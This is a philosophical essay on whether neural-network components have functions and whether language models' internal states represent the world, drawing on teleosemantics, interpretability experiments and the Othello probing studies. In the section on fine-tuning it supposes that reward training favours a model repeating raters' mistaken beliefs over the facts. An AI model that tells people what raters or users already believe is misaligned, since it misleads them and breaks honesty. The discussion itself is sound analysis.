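The philosopher Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), extends selected-effect functions from natural selection to learning. As Butlin explains the view, if natural selection or learning from feedback stabilises a feature in a population or a single system because of its effects, the feature has the function of producing those effects. A dog that gets a biscuit whenever it scratches at the kitchen door keeps scratching, so the habit has the function of getting biscuits, even though none of the dog's ancestors did this.

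Shea lists the processes that create functions instead of seeking one formula for all of them. The list excludes Boorse's leaking hose, because the leak persists through its effects but not through selection or learning. A list can look arbitrary, so Shea also gives a reason for including learning. Like natural selection, learning builds complex systems that bring about outcomes robustly, meaning in varied circumstances. An example would be a sorter that recognises pandas from the side, in snow and half hidden by a tree.

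Butlin identifies five elements that selection and learning share when they create functions. They apply to the beetles on the hillside and to the picture sorter roughly as follows:

| Element | Beetles | Picture sorter |
|---|---|---|
| An entity with modifiable features | The population and its colours | The network and its weights |
| An environment | The hillside and its birds | The labelled photographs and the program that scores the outputs |
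| Inputs | The conditions that each generation meets | A photograph |
| Outputs | What the beetles' traits bring about | The probabilities for each label |
| Feedback | How many offspring the beetles leave | The comparison with the correct label |

On Butlin's account, a stabilised feature has the function of doing whatever caused it to become stable. The comparison between the beetle and the sorter is weakest for their outputs. A beetle affects its surroundings in many ways, but during training the sorter's labels affect only the feedback, not which photograph comes next. Butlin thinks this difference matters a great deal for whether a system is an agent, but he does not require such effects on the surroundings for functions.

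He also concedes that the analogy is imperfect. Natural selection sorts a varied population, whereas gradient descent changes a single system in a calculated direction. In the single-unit network, the input was 2, the engineer wanted an output of 3, and the weight began at 0.5. The engineer could have used something close to selection by making five copies with weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their losses would be 3.92, 2.88, 2, 1.28 and 0.72, so the engineer would keep the copy with the weight of 0.9, delete the others and make new variants of the survivor. Gradient descent also went from 0.5 to 0.9 in one step, but it did so by adjusting the weight of one network.

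The engineer kept the copy with the weight of 0.9 after it had produced an output of 1.8. In gradient descent, the rule reached 0.9 before any network had used that weight, because it calculated from the slope at 0.5 what a small increase would do. This looks like a problem for Shea and Butlin, because selected-effect functions depend on what earlier examples of a thing did, and here there were none.

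But a mutation doesn't have a selected-effect function when it first appears either. The function depends on why the feature stays, and gradient descent does make features stay because of their effects. When the weight reaches 1.5, the output is 3, the error is zero and the rule doesn't change the weight. If the weight is lowered to 1.4, the output falls to 2.8, and the next steps raise the weight to 1.44, then 1.464, and back towards 1.5. The weight stays near 1.5 because that value gave the output the engineer wanted. Shea's word "stabilised" therefore describes this process better than "selected".

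The same test shows that surviving training is not enough for a function. Suppose the unit has a second weight, connected to an input that is always 0. The slope for this weight is the error times 0, so training leaves it at whatever value it started with. Both weights are there at the end of training, but only the first is there because of what it does.

In one respect, gradient descent separates the contributions of parts better than natural selection does. An animal survives or dies as a whole, which is why loud hearts spread along with strong ones, whereas the training rule calculates a separate slope for every weight. But training can still preserve what the engineers would regard as faults. Suppose that most of the pandas in the training photographs are sitting among bamboo. Responding to bamboo then lowers the loss, just as responding to black-and-white fur does. The noise of a heart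 was a by-product that didn't help animals survive, but the response to bamboo helps the sorter classify its training photographs correctly. On the training account, responding to bamboo is therefore also a function of the panda unit.

The engineers might also have swapped the labels "panda" and "sofa" by mistake. Training would then preserve parts that cause the sorter to label pandas "sofa", and judged by their history, these parts would be working perfectly. So training can supply a standard that differs from what anybody intended. This should suit people who want functions that don't depend on an observer.

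Butlin tries to strengthen the case for norms, in the thin sense of standards of better and worse, by pointing out that learning itself always has a function, because every real learning process comes from either natural selection or an intelligent designer. This helps with animals, but in a network it may also bring in the engineers' purposes. They chose gradient descent to lower the loss, so the standard for the parts could be partly theirs after all. The swapped labels suggest that it isn't *only* theirs, since the parts do what training preserved them for even though the engineers wanted something else.

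During pre-training, a language model gets feedback only on its predictions of the next word. A unit that is active when the subject of a sentence is plural may persist because it helps the model predict "are" instead of "is". Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that function-based theories of content became credible as accounts of organisms selected for things like feeding and fleeing, and lose that credibility when applied to systems selected for linguistic adequacy. This is a reason to doubt that the unit is about anything in the world, but the unit could still have the function of helping to predict verbs, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood without being about anything.

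### Taking parts out

Someone who wants to know what a unit does now can ignore this history and study the finished network. The easiest method is to record when the unit is active, but this can mislead. According to Landau and Keren, Gröger and colleagues showed mathematically in 2026 that larger models have more accidental correlations between their activations and whatever property a researcher is looking for. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many reported similarities between different models disappeared. A unit that is active for pandas may likewise contribute nothing to the label.

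Interpretability researchers therefore interfere with the unit and watch what happens to the output. Removing a component's contribution is called ablation. The crudest version sets the unit's activity to zero, but the unit may never normally have that value. If its activity usually lies between 4 and 6, a sudden zero may disrupt later units in ways unrelated to pandas. Replacing the activity with its average, say 5, keeps the usual level while removing the information about which photograph the network received.

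Researchers can also transfer activity from one run to another, which is called activation patching. They show the network a photograph of a panda, record the unit's activity, then show it a photograph of a bus and insert the recorded value. If the probability of "panda" rises for the bus, the unit's activity is enough to push the network towards that label. Ablation instead tests whether the network can still produce the label without the unit.

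Suppose researchers try ablation on a picture sorter with 100 photographs of pandas and 100 of buses, and hold two units, A and B, at their average activity:

| Units held at their average | Pandas labelled "panda" | Buses labelled "bus" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 95 |
| A | 40 | 94 |
| B | 90 | 95 |
| A and B | 11 | 94 |

Unit A clearly contributes to labelling pandas and has little to do with labelling buses. Unit B looks almost idle when the researchers remove it alone, because the network loses only 2 correct labels. Removing A alone loses 52, but removing both loses 81, well above the combined 54. B must do something that matters much more when A is missing. Similarly, if a surgeon removed Cummins's left kidney and found the patient well, the surgeon could not conclude that the kidney had done nothing. An experiment that removes one component at a time can therefore miss a causal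 role.

The researchers can measure A's effect without any standard of correct working. They count how often the network gives one label, and they could conclude merely that A contributes to the output "panda" for these photographs. Suppose the network also labels 30 out of 100 black-and-white dogs "panda", and the number drops to 4 when the researchers hold A at its average. By the same reasoning, A contributes to the network's capacity to mislabel dogs. The tests give no reason to treat helping to label pandas as A's job and helping to mislabel dogs as an accident.

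That preference comes from the researchers' choice of what to explain. They call the pandas the task and the dogs the errors because they already know what they want from a picture sorter. Cummins's account allows this, since a causal-role function is relative to some capacity we want to explain. But if a fault in the computer's memory corrupts the weights that feed A, the account has the same trouble it has with a heart that cannot pump. The researchers need a standard to say that A is now broken, and they already relied on one when they decided which labels to count as correct.

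### Do the makers' aims reach the parts?

Hurshman argues in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that the intentions of the people who made an opaque neural network can't supply this standard for its components. The engineers have no beliefs about the mechanisms at that level, so they can't intend a component to do one thing and not another. In an ordinary artefact, the makers' intentions do extend to the parts. A radio engineer puts in a particular component because the engineer believes it will filter out unwanted frequencies, and the belief and the intention together give the component its function.

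Iwan Williams responded to Hurshman at ESPP (2026), the meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. In the abstract of the talk, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Williams proposes that people's intentions can indirectly give the parts functions. (Etiological functions come from a thing's causal history, and metasemantics is the study of what gives something its content.) Williams starts with the whole system, which has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot offered by a company to answer factual questions has that function, even if it was trained to predict the next word. A component then has the deployment function of doing F if doing F contributes to the system's deployment function.

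On this account, a component can have the function of doing F even if nobody knows that it does F. Williams's example is ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans had no idea that structures on this scale existed. Williams contends that the minerals still had the function of forming them, because the structures made the concrete do what the Romans wanted.

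The example answers Hurshman if we share the intuition, which is a natural one, but it does less to show that intentions matter more than history. If Roman builders repeated the recipe because earlier walls had lasted, the minerals also have a selected-effect function on Millikan's account. To separate the two accounts, we have to imagine the first harbour wall built with this concrete. Like the bacterium's new enzyme, the minerals in that wall had no history of selection, but the builders wanted the wall to withstand the sea. On Williams's account, that intention was enough to give the minerals their function, whereas on Millikan's they were only useful.

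Williams thinks deployment functions improve on causal roles because they set a standard. The system is *supposed* to answer questions correctly, so a component that fails to make its characteristic contribution is malfunctioning, not just playing a different role. But under the definition, a component has its function because it contributes, and a corrupted panda unit contributes nothing. Read strictly, the definition implies that the corrupted unit has no function and so can't be failing to perform it. Whether the unit counts as malfunctioning then depends on what makes a contribution "characteristic".

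There are at least two ways to fill this gap. We could look at what the unit did before the fault. This appeals to history, but to the history of the unit's use rather than its training, so Williams could accept it. We could also look at other copies of the network, since companies often run many copies with the same weights. If the unit works in all the others, they show what the damaged one should contribute. Neither method applies to a fault that has been present in every copy from the start. If the panda unit has always relied on bamboo and misses a panda on bare rock, the sorter fails to do what people want even though every component is doing what it characteristically does.

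Different people may also have different aims for the same network. A librarian may use a chatbot to check facts, while a swindler uses it to write convincing lies. If use is enough to give the system a deployment function, a component that blocks false statements works properly for the librarian but obstructs the function that the system has for the swindler. Williams could rank designers' aims above users' aims, or accept that a component can have several functions at once. The second option seems better to me because it fits how we talk about tools. A screwdriver can be for turning screws and, in a particular kitchen, for opening tins.

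How these influences combine is still an open question. The Danish research programme *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, in which Williams takes part, lists among its questions how a component's function relates to the training objective and what role the intentions of users and designers play.

### One unit in three settings

The three accounts often agree, so we need cases that show where they differ. In the first case, the panda unit does what it did in training, as part of a sorter that labels photographs. In the second, a wildlife charity wants to count badgers in a wood. The sorter has no label for badgers, but their black-and-white faces activate the panda unit, so the charity reads the unit's activity directly, without changing the weights. In the third, an engineer copies the unit, along with everything that feeds it, into a second network whose other weights are random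 and untrained.

| Setting | Function from training | Causal role | Function from human aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling photographs | Detecting pandas | Helps to produce the label "panda" | Detecting pandas |
| Counting badgers | Detecting pandas | Helps to pick out badgers | Detecting badgers |
| Copied into the untrained network | Detecting pandas, if the copy inherits it | None in labelling | None until somebody uses the network |

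The accounts disagree about which of the unit's responses in the wood are mistakes. If a walker passes the camera in a T-shirt with a panda on it, the unit becomes active. By the standard of its training, that response is correct and every response to a badger is a mistake. The charity would count the T-shirt response as the mistake and the badger responses as correct. Penguins' flippers are no longer for flying, but they have undergone a long period of selection for swimming, whereas the unit has had no training on badgers. If the charity trained the network further with feedback about badgers, the unit's recent history would gradually come to match its use.

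The training account still applies after the sorter has stopped learning, because a function that depends on the past remains when the process that created it ends. Butlin holds the same view about agency in systems that engineers have "frozen" after training.

The accounts disagree most about the copied unit. The engineer presumably copied it because it detected pandas, so it keeps its function on Millikan's account, although the random weights beyond it don't turn its activity into any particular label. A surgeon would similarly say that a donated heart on its way to a patient is for pumping, even though it isn't pumping at the moment. The copied unit has no role in labelling on Cummins's account, because the second network cannot label anything. If somebody then connects the unit to an alarm meant to ring for pandas, the unit acquires both a causal role and a deployment function without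 any training.

A copy still has a history, through its original. We can remove even that by imagining a network whose random starting weights happen to equal those of the trained sorter. This is very unlikely, since even ten weights with 256 possible values each can be set in about 1.2 × 10²⁴ ways, and the sorter has far more. But philosophers have long discussed the equivalent case for people, Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being that lightning produces by accident in a swamp. As Landau and Keren describe Shea's view, Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but could acquire it as he learned from feedback.

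If we treat functions in the same way, the parts of the accidental network have none on the first day. Yet the network would sort photographs as well as the trained one, and no experiment could tell them apart. This supports Williams's main argument against relying on training history. Williams points out that interpretability researchers want to predict failures, reduce harmful behaviour and build models that serve people better, and that these aims mostly don't depend on how a network came about. A researcher would repair either network in the same way.

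History is still often useful to such a researcher. Someone who knows the training photographs were full of bamboo can predict that the sorter will miss pandas on bare rock. Williams could reply that the history is only evidence of what the unit does, just as fossils are evidence about an animal without being part of it. That seems right about prediction. But the effect of such units on the loss can explain why separate training runs keep producing them, which neither the unit's present role nor anyone's present aims can do.

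### Can something that does not maintain itself have working parts?

This may seem to ignore what is special about organisms. *Toward aitiopoietic cognition* (Veloz 2025) contrasts machine learning systems with living things, which constantly rebuild their own components using energy from their surroundings. On Veloz's account, an organism's goals arise from its need to preserve itself, whereas a learning machine has goals only in the sense that people set it a target, and hitting that target doesn't affect its physical survival.

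Veloz is writing about whole systems, but on the organisational account of function, the contrast becomes an objection to the claim that parts of a network have functions. The heart helps maintain the organism that maintains it, but the panda unit doesn't help maintain the sorter. A sorter that labels every panda "sofa" uses as much electricity as one that labels them all correctly, and its chip lasts as long. If functions require self-maintenance, no part of the sorter has a function.

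The objection assumes that self-maintenance is the only source of functions. Butlin mentions in a note that Shea allows a contribution to an organism's persistence to ground a function, but for Shea this is one source among several. We also have good reason to think that there are other sources, since corkscrews and Langley's launching apparatus have functions even though they do not maintain themselves. Someone who accepts this can agree that the panda unit lacks the kind of function that a heart has on the organisational account, and still hold that it gets a function from training or from human aims.

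Another reply is that the sorter does maintain itself, with help. People keep paying to run a network that labels photographs well and delete one that doesn't, so the unit's work helps to preserve the network that contains it. But this reply counts too much as self-maintenance. The sorter, like the two rocks in the stream, does not produce or repair its own parts. If the reply works at all, it applies to a larger system of people and machines, in which the people do the maintaining.

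Some machines do correct themselves in a more limited way. *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that an artefact's compensatory mechanisms can define what counts as the artefact being broken, without anyone explicitly intending it. A device that keeps an antenna pointed at one satellite, turning it back whenever the wind moves it, seems to have a correct position built in. The weight that returned to 1.5 after a disturbance behaved similarly, but only during training. Once engineers freeze the weights, nothing in the sorter restores a corrupted one.

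Veloz's argument allows for this gap to close. Veloz suggests several ways machines might come closer to organisms, including evolutionary algorithms and homeostatic regulation, which keeps a system's internal conditions within the limits it needs to survive. A robot that found its own electricity and repaired its own damaged weights could have parts with functions even on the organisational account. Its panda unit would have a function on that account only if recognising pandas helped the robot do these things.

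## Do a network's internal states represent anything?

Even if training gave the panda unit the function of detecting pandas, its activity might lack the content *panda* and only make the label "panda" more probable, as pressing a button makes a doorbell ring. The main attempt to explain content in terms of function is a family of theories called teleosemantics. Philosophers developed these theories for simple animals, and their usual example is a frog.

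### A frog, a fly and a pellet

When a fly crosses a frog's field of vision, certain cells in the frog's retina become active and the tongue strikes. The cells carry information about flies, because they are more likely to be active when a fly is there than when it isn't. But many things carry information. Cojocariu gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age although nobody thinks they have content. The rings also can't be mistaken. If a tree forms no ring in a very dry year, the person who counts the rings and gets its age wrong is the one making the mistake.

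According to teleosemantics, a state represents what it has the function of carrying information about. Frogs whose cells responded to flies ate more and left more offspring, so frogs today have such cells partly because their ancestors' cells carried information about flies. The account allows for error. If a frog snaps at a passing pellet, its cells have failed to perform their function, and the frog has misrepresented the pellet as a fly.

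A state can even be wrong most of the time. Suppose a rabbit runs for its burrow whenever a shadow crosses the grass, and that out of every 100 shadows, 95 come from clouds and 5 from hawks. The state that makes the rabbit run represents hawks, because running from hawks saved its ancestors' lives, while running from clouds did them no good. The 95 runs from clouds are therefore false alarms. If a state represented whatever usually goes with it, the rabbit's state would represent clouds.

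The best-known difficulty for teleosemantics is that a history rarely singles out one content. Where frogs evolved, nearly every small dark moving thing was a fly, and nearly every fly was food. The history of the cells fits all three descriptions, but they disagree about which snaps are mistakes:

| The frog snaps at | If the content is "fly" | If it is "small dark moving thing" | If it is "food" |
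|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A dark pellet rolling past | Mistaken | Correct | Mistaken |
| A fly with no food value | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |
| A dark scrap of meat drifting past | Mistaken | Correct | Correct |

Neander held that the frog's signal represents a small dark moving thing, because the eye's own job is to respond to how things look. If a fly turns out to be worthless as food, nothing has gone wrong in the eye. But then nothing has gone wrong in the eye when the frog snaps at a pellet either, and that was supposed to be the standard case of error. Millikan held that the signal represents food, since the parts of the frog that use the signal needed food to do their own jobs. On Shea's account, as Williams explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), we should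 ask which property of the things caught explains why frogs kept snapping at them. Being small and black does not explain it, but being a fly or being nutritious does. That leaves two candidates, because catching the fly and getting the food were parts of the same success, like moving blood and carrying oxygen.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, consider such worries misguided if we treat theories of content as scientific explanations and not as metaphysics. This is reasonable for the frog, because a biologist can explain its feeding well with any of the three contents. It is less satisfying for a language model, because we want to know whether the model's states are about words or the things they name, and the two occur together much as small dark shapes and flies did for the frog.

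### Two conditions

A language model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. It passes the vectors through many layers to produce a probability for every possible next token. In pre-training it receives only text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained this way cannot connect words to what they refer to. They imagined two castaways on neighbouring islands who exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and starts replying itself. It can send sensible-looking messages about coconuts without having linked the signal "coconut" to a coconut.

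Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail eventually, for example when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, but they do not base their argument on this, since good answers might still come from states that are only about signals.

On one account, a network's internal state represents something in the world if it meets two conditions. The first is informational: the state must carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain. The second is historical: evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because it carried that information. On this account, a model could meet both conditions without having a mind or understanding language, just as cells in the visual cortex represent edges without knowing anything about them.

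The informational condition is the easier one to meet. What people write about coconuts depends partly on what coconuts are like, so patterns in their writing reflect the fruit as well as the writers. The network's connection to coconuts runs through other people, but so do many of our own connections to the world. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, yet we can think about it because others have told us about it. Williams doubts that the connection is tight enough, because people often talk about things that are absent, past, merely possible or fictional. A single occurrence of "coconut" is indeed poor evidence that one is nearby, but Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on patterns across a huge body of text. Those patterns can reveal that coconuts have shells and grow on palms even if no writer had a coconut in sight.

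A model's vectors will also carry information about many other things, such as its writers' spelling habits, so the historical condition has to determine what the vectors represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning satisfies this condition and, more tentatively, that pre-training sometimes does.

### Does fine-tuning reward truth or agreement?

In a common form of fine-tuning, the language model produces several answers to the same question, and people rank them for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Engineers train another network, the reward model, to predict these rankings. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores as the reward.

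Suppose that true answers usually score better than false ones. The states that help the model give true answers will then tend to persist. Whether an answer is true depends on the world and not just on which words commonly go together, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states acquire the function of carrying information about the world. The states can have this function even though the model's answers are often fabricated, just as the rabbit's state represents hawks despite 95 false alarms.

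The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if fine-tuning made the difference between having intentionality and lacking it, since fine-tuning is a relatively marginal procedure and isn't what makes language models so impressive. In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what the models can do. They could also answer that the amount of change doesn't matter. If selection begins to keep a wing because it helps a bird swim, the wing acquires that function while its shape is still almost the same.

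Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a strange consequence of their theory. Like the accidental picture sorter, a model that has only been pre-trained might, by an extraordinary coincidence, end up with exactly the same weights as a fine-tuned one. Any states that get their content from fine-tuning would have that content in the fine-tuned model but lack it in the other. Anyone who finds this hard to believe has some reason to share Grindrod's discomfort.

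*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies the same kind of theory but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts what their states represent towards what people believe, as expressed in texts and in the judgements of people who rate the models' answers.

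Raters' beliefs are a serious candidate for what a model's internal state represents. Suppose that raters judge a model's answers to 100 questions from memory, and that they are right about 90 of them. The model will be rewarded 90 times if its state makes it answer according to the facts, but all 100 times if its state makes it answer according to what the raters believe. Training will therefore favour agreement with the raters wherever their beliefs conflict with the facts.

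This looks like the frog's problem, with "fact" and "belief" in place of "fly" and "small dark moving thing", but mistakes have different consequences in the two cases. A frog gets no nourishment from swallowing a pellet that looks like a fly, whereas a model gets the full reward for repeating a rater's mistake. The history of the frog's cells therefore gives some reason to say they represent flies, while the history of the model's states gives a reason to say they represent what the raters believe.

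Coelho Mollo and Millière could still point out that some rewards need not depend on anyone's beliefs. If a computer runs the programs a model writes and rewards only those that work, a program that everyone wrongly expects to work gets no reward. It would be more plausible that the states such training preserves are about something other than opinion, though perhaps only about how programs behave.

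If the models' internal states represent people's beliefs rather than the world, the models may work just as well. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that competence in dealing with the world, at least in the case of understanding, does not require states directed at the world. Someone who knew exactly what doctors believe, and nothing else about medicine, could give good medical advice wherever doctors are right.

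### Borrowed standards and missing contact

Cojocariu thinks that no form of text-based training is enough to make a network's internal states represent the world. When a frog's internal states are wrong, the frog itself goes hungry. In fine-tuning, the raters are the ones in touch with the world, and the model receives only a number that makes similar text more or less likely. On his view, the model's training is connected to the world only through the raters.

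But it seems a state can have content even when the standards for judging it come from someone else. A dog that searches luggage for explosives gets a biscuit when its handler is satisfied, and if it makes a mistake during training, it only misses out on the biscuit. Its excitement at a suitcase still seems to be about explosives.

But the dog can smell the explosives, and Cojocariu makes a separate argument about this kind of contact. The frog's cells stop firing when the fly leaves, but nothing comparable happens in a language model when a fire goes out. He imagines settlers on Mars who have brought a model trained on Earth. They soon use words differently, since "outside" now means a deadly vacuum, but the model's output still includes suggestions to step outside for fresh air. Its output continues to reflect texts about Earth until engineers train it on new ones.

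The Mars example shows that the model's states do not change when the world does, but it is less clear that they are therefore about nothing. A sailor who has heard no news for a year may believe that a dead king is still alive. This belief is false, but it is still about the king. Cojocariu could answer that the sailor learned language with the help of earlier encounters with people and things. He says that a child already has a connection with cats before learning the word "cat", and the word is added to that connection. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant in their Brains Blog post that language models differ substantially from animals because they depend completely on people's contact with the world, but they don't think this rules out content.

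Cojocariu's own theory also creates a problem for his use of the frog. He sides with philosophers who hold that minds without language connect with the world but have no content, and he treats the frog's "misrepresentation" as the theorist's description. If he is right, teleosemantics is already wrong about frogs, and its failure for language models would not result from moving it from organisms to machines.

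### Othello without a board

Coelho Mollo and Millière's more tentative argument concerns pre-training and starts from how efficiently a network can store information. Suppose a collection of texts gives the capitals of 50 countries, each in 40 different wordings. A network could store all 2,000 sentences separately, or it could store 90 items, the 50 facts and 40 wordings, and combine them as needed. The second method needs far less storage and also works for combinations missing from the texts. So training to predict words may favour states that track what the words are about.

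Their best evidence is an experiment that Kenneth Li and colleagues published in 2023. Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player puts down a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then turn over. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move from transcripts of games, which list only the squares played. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board, but they found that its internal activity encoded the state of the board after each move.

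Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found a simpler description of this code. The network recorded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black or white. Each label corresponded to a direction in the space of the network's activity, so the researchers could change the record for a square by pushing the activity in the matching direction.

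The opening of a game shows what such a change should do. The game starts with white discs on d4 and e5 and black discs on d5 and e4. Black plays on d3, which turns over the white disc on d4. White's only legal moves are now c3, e3 and c5. Suppose we change the network's record so that d4 is white again. If the network uses the record to make its predictions, it should drop c3, keep e3 and c5, and add d2, d6 and f4, to match White's legal moves on the altered board.

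Nanda and colleagues made changes of this kind, and the network's predictions shifted to fit the altered board. As with the panda unit, changing the activity is a better test than just recording it. The result also counts against the idea that the network has only memorized which moves tend to follow which. If it had, its predictions should have stayed the same, because the list of moves it had received did not change.

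The record of the board therefore seems to satisfy both conditions. It carries information about the position, and training kept it because that information improved the predictions. It can also be wrong, if it shows a disc as "mine" when the moves so far make it "yours". So it is hard to argue that this pre-trained network can represent only which tokens occur together.

But Othello is an unusually favourable case, as Coelho Mollo and Millière admit, because it has a fixed set of pieces and exact rules. The moves also determine the position, so anyone with a transcript and the rules can work out what is on every square without seeing a board. By contrast, no amount of text determines which city is the capital of Poland today. The experiment shows that learning to predict a text can produce states about the structure that generated it, but it does not show that such states can be about things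 that might change while the text stays the same.

### Maps that nobody reads

Some researchers hope to find content in the arrangement of a network's states instead of in any single state. A map represents a country partly because places that are close together in the country are close together on the map. Williams calls this a structural correspondence, which means that the parts of one thing can be paired with the parts of another so that their relations match. The matching relations can be of different kinds. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to excite each other strongly.

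Language models contain many such correspondences. Abdou and colleagues (2021), whose work Williams discusses, gave models prompts that mentioned colours such as violet, turquoise and olive. The similarities between the resulting patterns of activity matched the similarities between the colours to a modest but statistically significant degree. Gurnee and Tegmark found that when a prompt mentioned a historical event, activity along certain dimensions fell between the activity for earlier and later events.

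Williams warns against treating these findings as proof of content, because correspondences are easy to find. The distances between patterns in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the frog's brain does not represent asteroids. Drawing on Shea, he requires that the system *exploit* the correspondence. The relations between the internal states must affect what the system does, and their match with the outside things must help to explain why it succeeds. If neurons differed slightly in colour and their colours happened to match something in the environment, the colours would not represent it, because no process in the brain responds to the colour of neurons.

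There is some evidence that language models respond to relations between their own states. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied how models answer questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" and found a step that amounts to adding one vector to another. To illustrate with made-up vectors of two numbers, if the vector for France were (2, 1) and the vector for Paris were (2, 4), the difference would be (0, 3). Adding that difference to a vector for Poland of (5, 1) would give (5, 4), which should be near the vector for Warsaw. When the researchers took the vector that a model had added for Poland and inserted it while the model was working on China, the answer became "Beijing". Often the insertion made the correct city more probable but did not make it the answer, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect.

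This supports the claim that relations between vectors affect the answers, but it leaves open whether the match with real countries and cities explains the model's success. People use the words "navy" and "blue" in similar contexts partly because the colours are similar, so states that match the *use* of colour words will incidentally match the colours too. Which match matters depends on what the model is succeeding at. Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, looks to training to settle this, so the appeal to structure also depends on what training rewards. He thinks that pre-training rewards only probable continuations, since a false sentence that people often write scores as well as a true one. Fine-tuning is more promising because it rewards answers for what they mean. Williams concludes that there is a serious possibility that models trained only on text represent the real world, but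 that this still has to be tested.

### If Poland moved its capital

Williams has an example that distinguishes most of these views. Suppose a language model has a state that becomes active when a text contains a question about the capital of Poland, and that makes "Warsaw" the most probable answer. The state correlates with both a fact about the city and writers' usual habit of putting "Warsaw" after such words. Then Poland moves its capital to Kraków, and for a short while hardly anyone hears about it. The engineers do not retrain the model, so it still answers "Warsaw".

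We can extend the example to a later time, when everyone has heard the news but most existing texts still name Warsaw. Whether the state is in error depends on what it represents:

| | If it represents the usual next word | If it represents what people believe | If it represents which city is the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| After the move, before the news spreads | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |
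| After the news spreads, while old texts predominate | Correct | Mistaken | Mistaken |

For a model that has had only pre-training, *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* and Williams both favour saying that the state represents the usual next word, so it is correct throughout. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from economy might suggest that it represents the capital, because tracking 50 capitals takes fewer resources than memorising 2,000 sentences. But the 50 stored items could equally be what writers usually say, which would take no more resources. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim content from pre-training only for limited domains, so they need not insist that the state represents the capital.

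If the model has been fine-tuned for accuracy, Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that the state represents which city is the capital, so it becomes mistaken on the day the capital moves. Williams thinks this is possible if the state's match with real capitals helps explain the model's success. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* favours the view that the state represents what people believe, so it becomes mistaken only when the news spreads. For Cojocariu, the state has no content of its own and is never mistaken, although someone who relies on the model's answer may be.

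The disagreement about the fine-tuned model partly depends on how it was trained. If the raters rewarded answers that sounded right to them, their beliefs explain why the state persisted. If they looked up each answer in an official register and corrected their own mistakes, the facts explain it better. States in two models that give the same answers might therefore differ in content, as might two states in one model.

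Typing the news into the model's prompt would not settle the question. If the model then answered "Kraków", it might be tracking the capital, what an informed person would now believe, or the words that usually follow such an announcement. Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's contents are "alien", because its training is so unlike anything an animal goes through. The state might then track some feature of the world or of texts that no English word picks out, and none of the table's columns would quite fit.

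### What about the sentences?

Coelho Mollo and Millière trace the meaning of a sentence on a screen to the internal states that produced it, though it might come from somewhere else. If those states have content, the sentence has meaning even if nobody interprets it. By contrast, if ants happened to trace the word "Warsaw" in the sand, their tracks would mean nothing until somebody read a meaning into them.

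*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* (2025) argues that language models' output has no literal meaning, because words have literal meaning only if whatever produces them has certain intentions, and language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. Even if this were true, people could still learn from the output, as they learn from tree rings.

Grindrod thinks we should start from theories of language instead of theories of mind. A word such as "Warsaw" belongs to a language that existed long before any language model, and it may keep its meaning when a model produces it. He applies Millikan's account of copying to words. Speakers keep using "Warsaw" because earlier uses helped people talk about that city. This gives the word its function, and a model that learned the word from those uses produces another copy of it.

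When a parrot has learned to say "Warsaw is lovely", we may hesitate to say that it has told us anything about Warsaw. But the English sentence can still mean that Warsaw is lovely, even if the parrot meant nothing by it. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* would deny that the parrot's words have even this literal meaning, so the dispute is over whether each new use of a word needs a fresh intention behind it or whether the intentions of earlier speakers are enough. This is harder to decide for a language model, because a parrot repeats what someone once said, whereas a model often writes sentences that no person has ever thought or said. A talking clock also assembles announcements, such as "eleven minutes past four", from recorded words, and these can be wrong, but somebody designed the clock to tell the time in this way.

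If Grindrod is right, the model's sentence "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" would become false the day Poland moved its capital, even if the internal state that produced it had only ever been about words.

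## When does a learning machine have goals?

A thing can have a function without having a goal. A heart can pump well or badly, but it isn't trying to pump. Butlin calls the heart's activity norm-governed because it can go better or worse by a standard that isn't arbitrary. A glacier's activity isn't norm-governed, because there is no wrong way for a glacier to carve a valley. Butlin regards agents, meaning systems that pursue goals, as a special kind of norm-governed thing. The picture sorter seems to be like the heart, because it has the function of labelling photographs but doesn't seem to pursue a goal. A program that learns to play a video game looks more like an agent, but it is hard to say why.

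### A bird learns to peck

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that an action is behaviour governed by thought. Butlin sets out his account as three conditions:

1. The system has an internal state that is correlated with some feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state is correlated with the feature.

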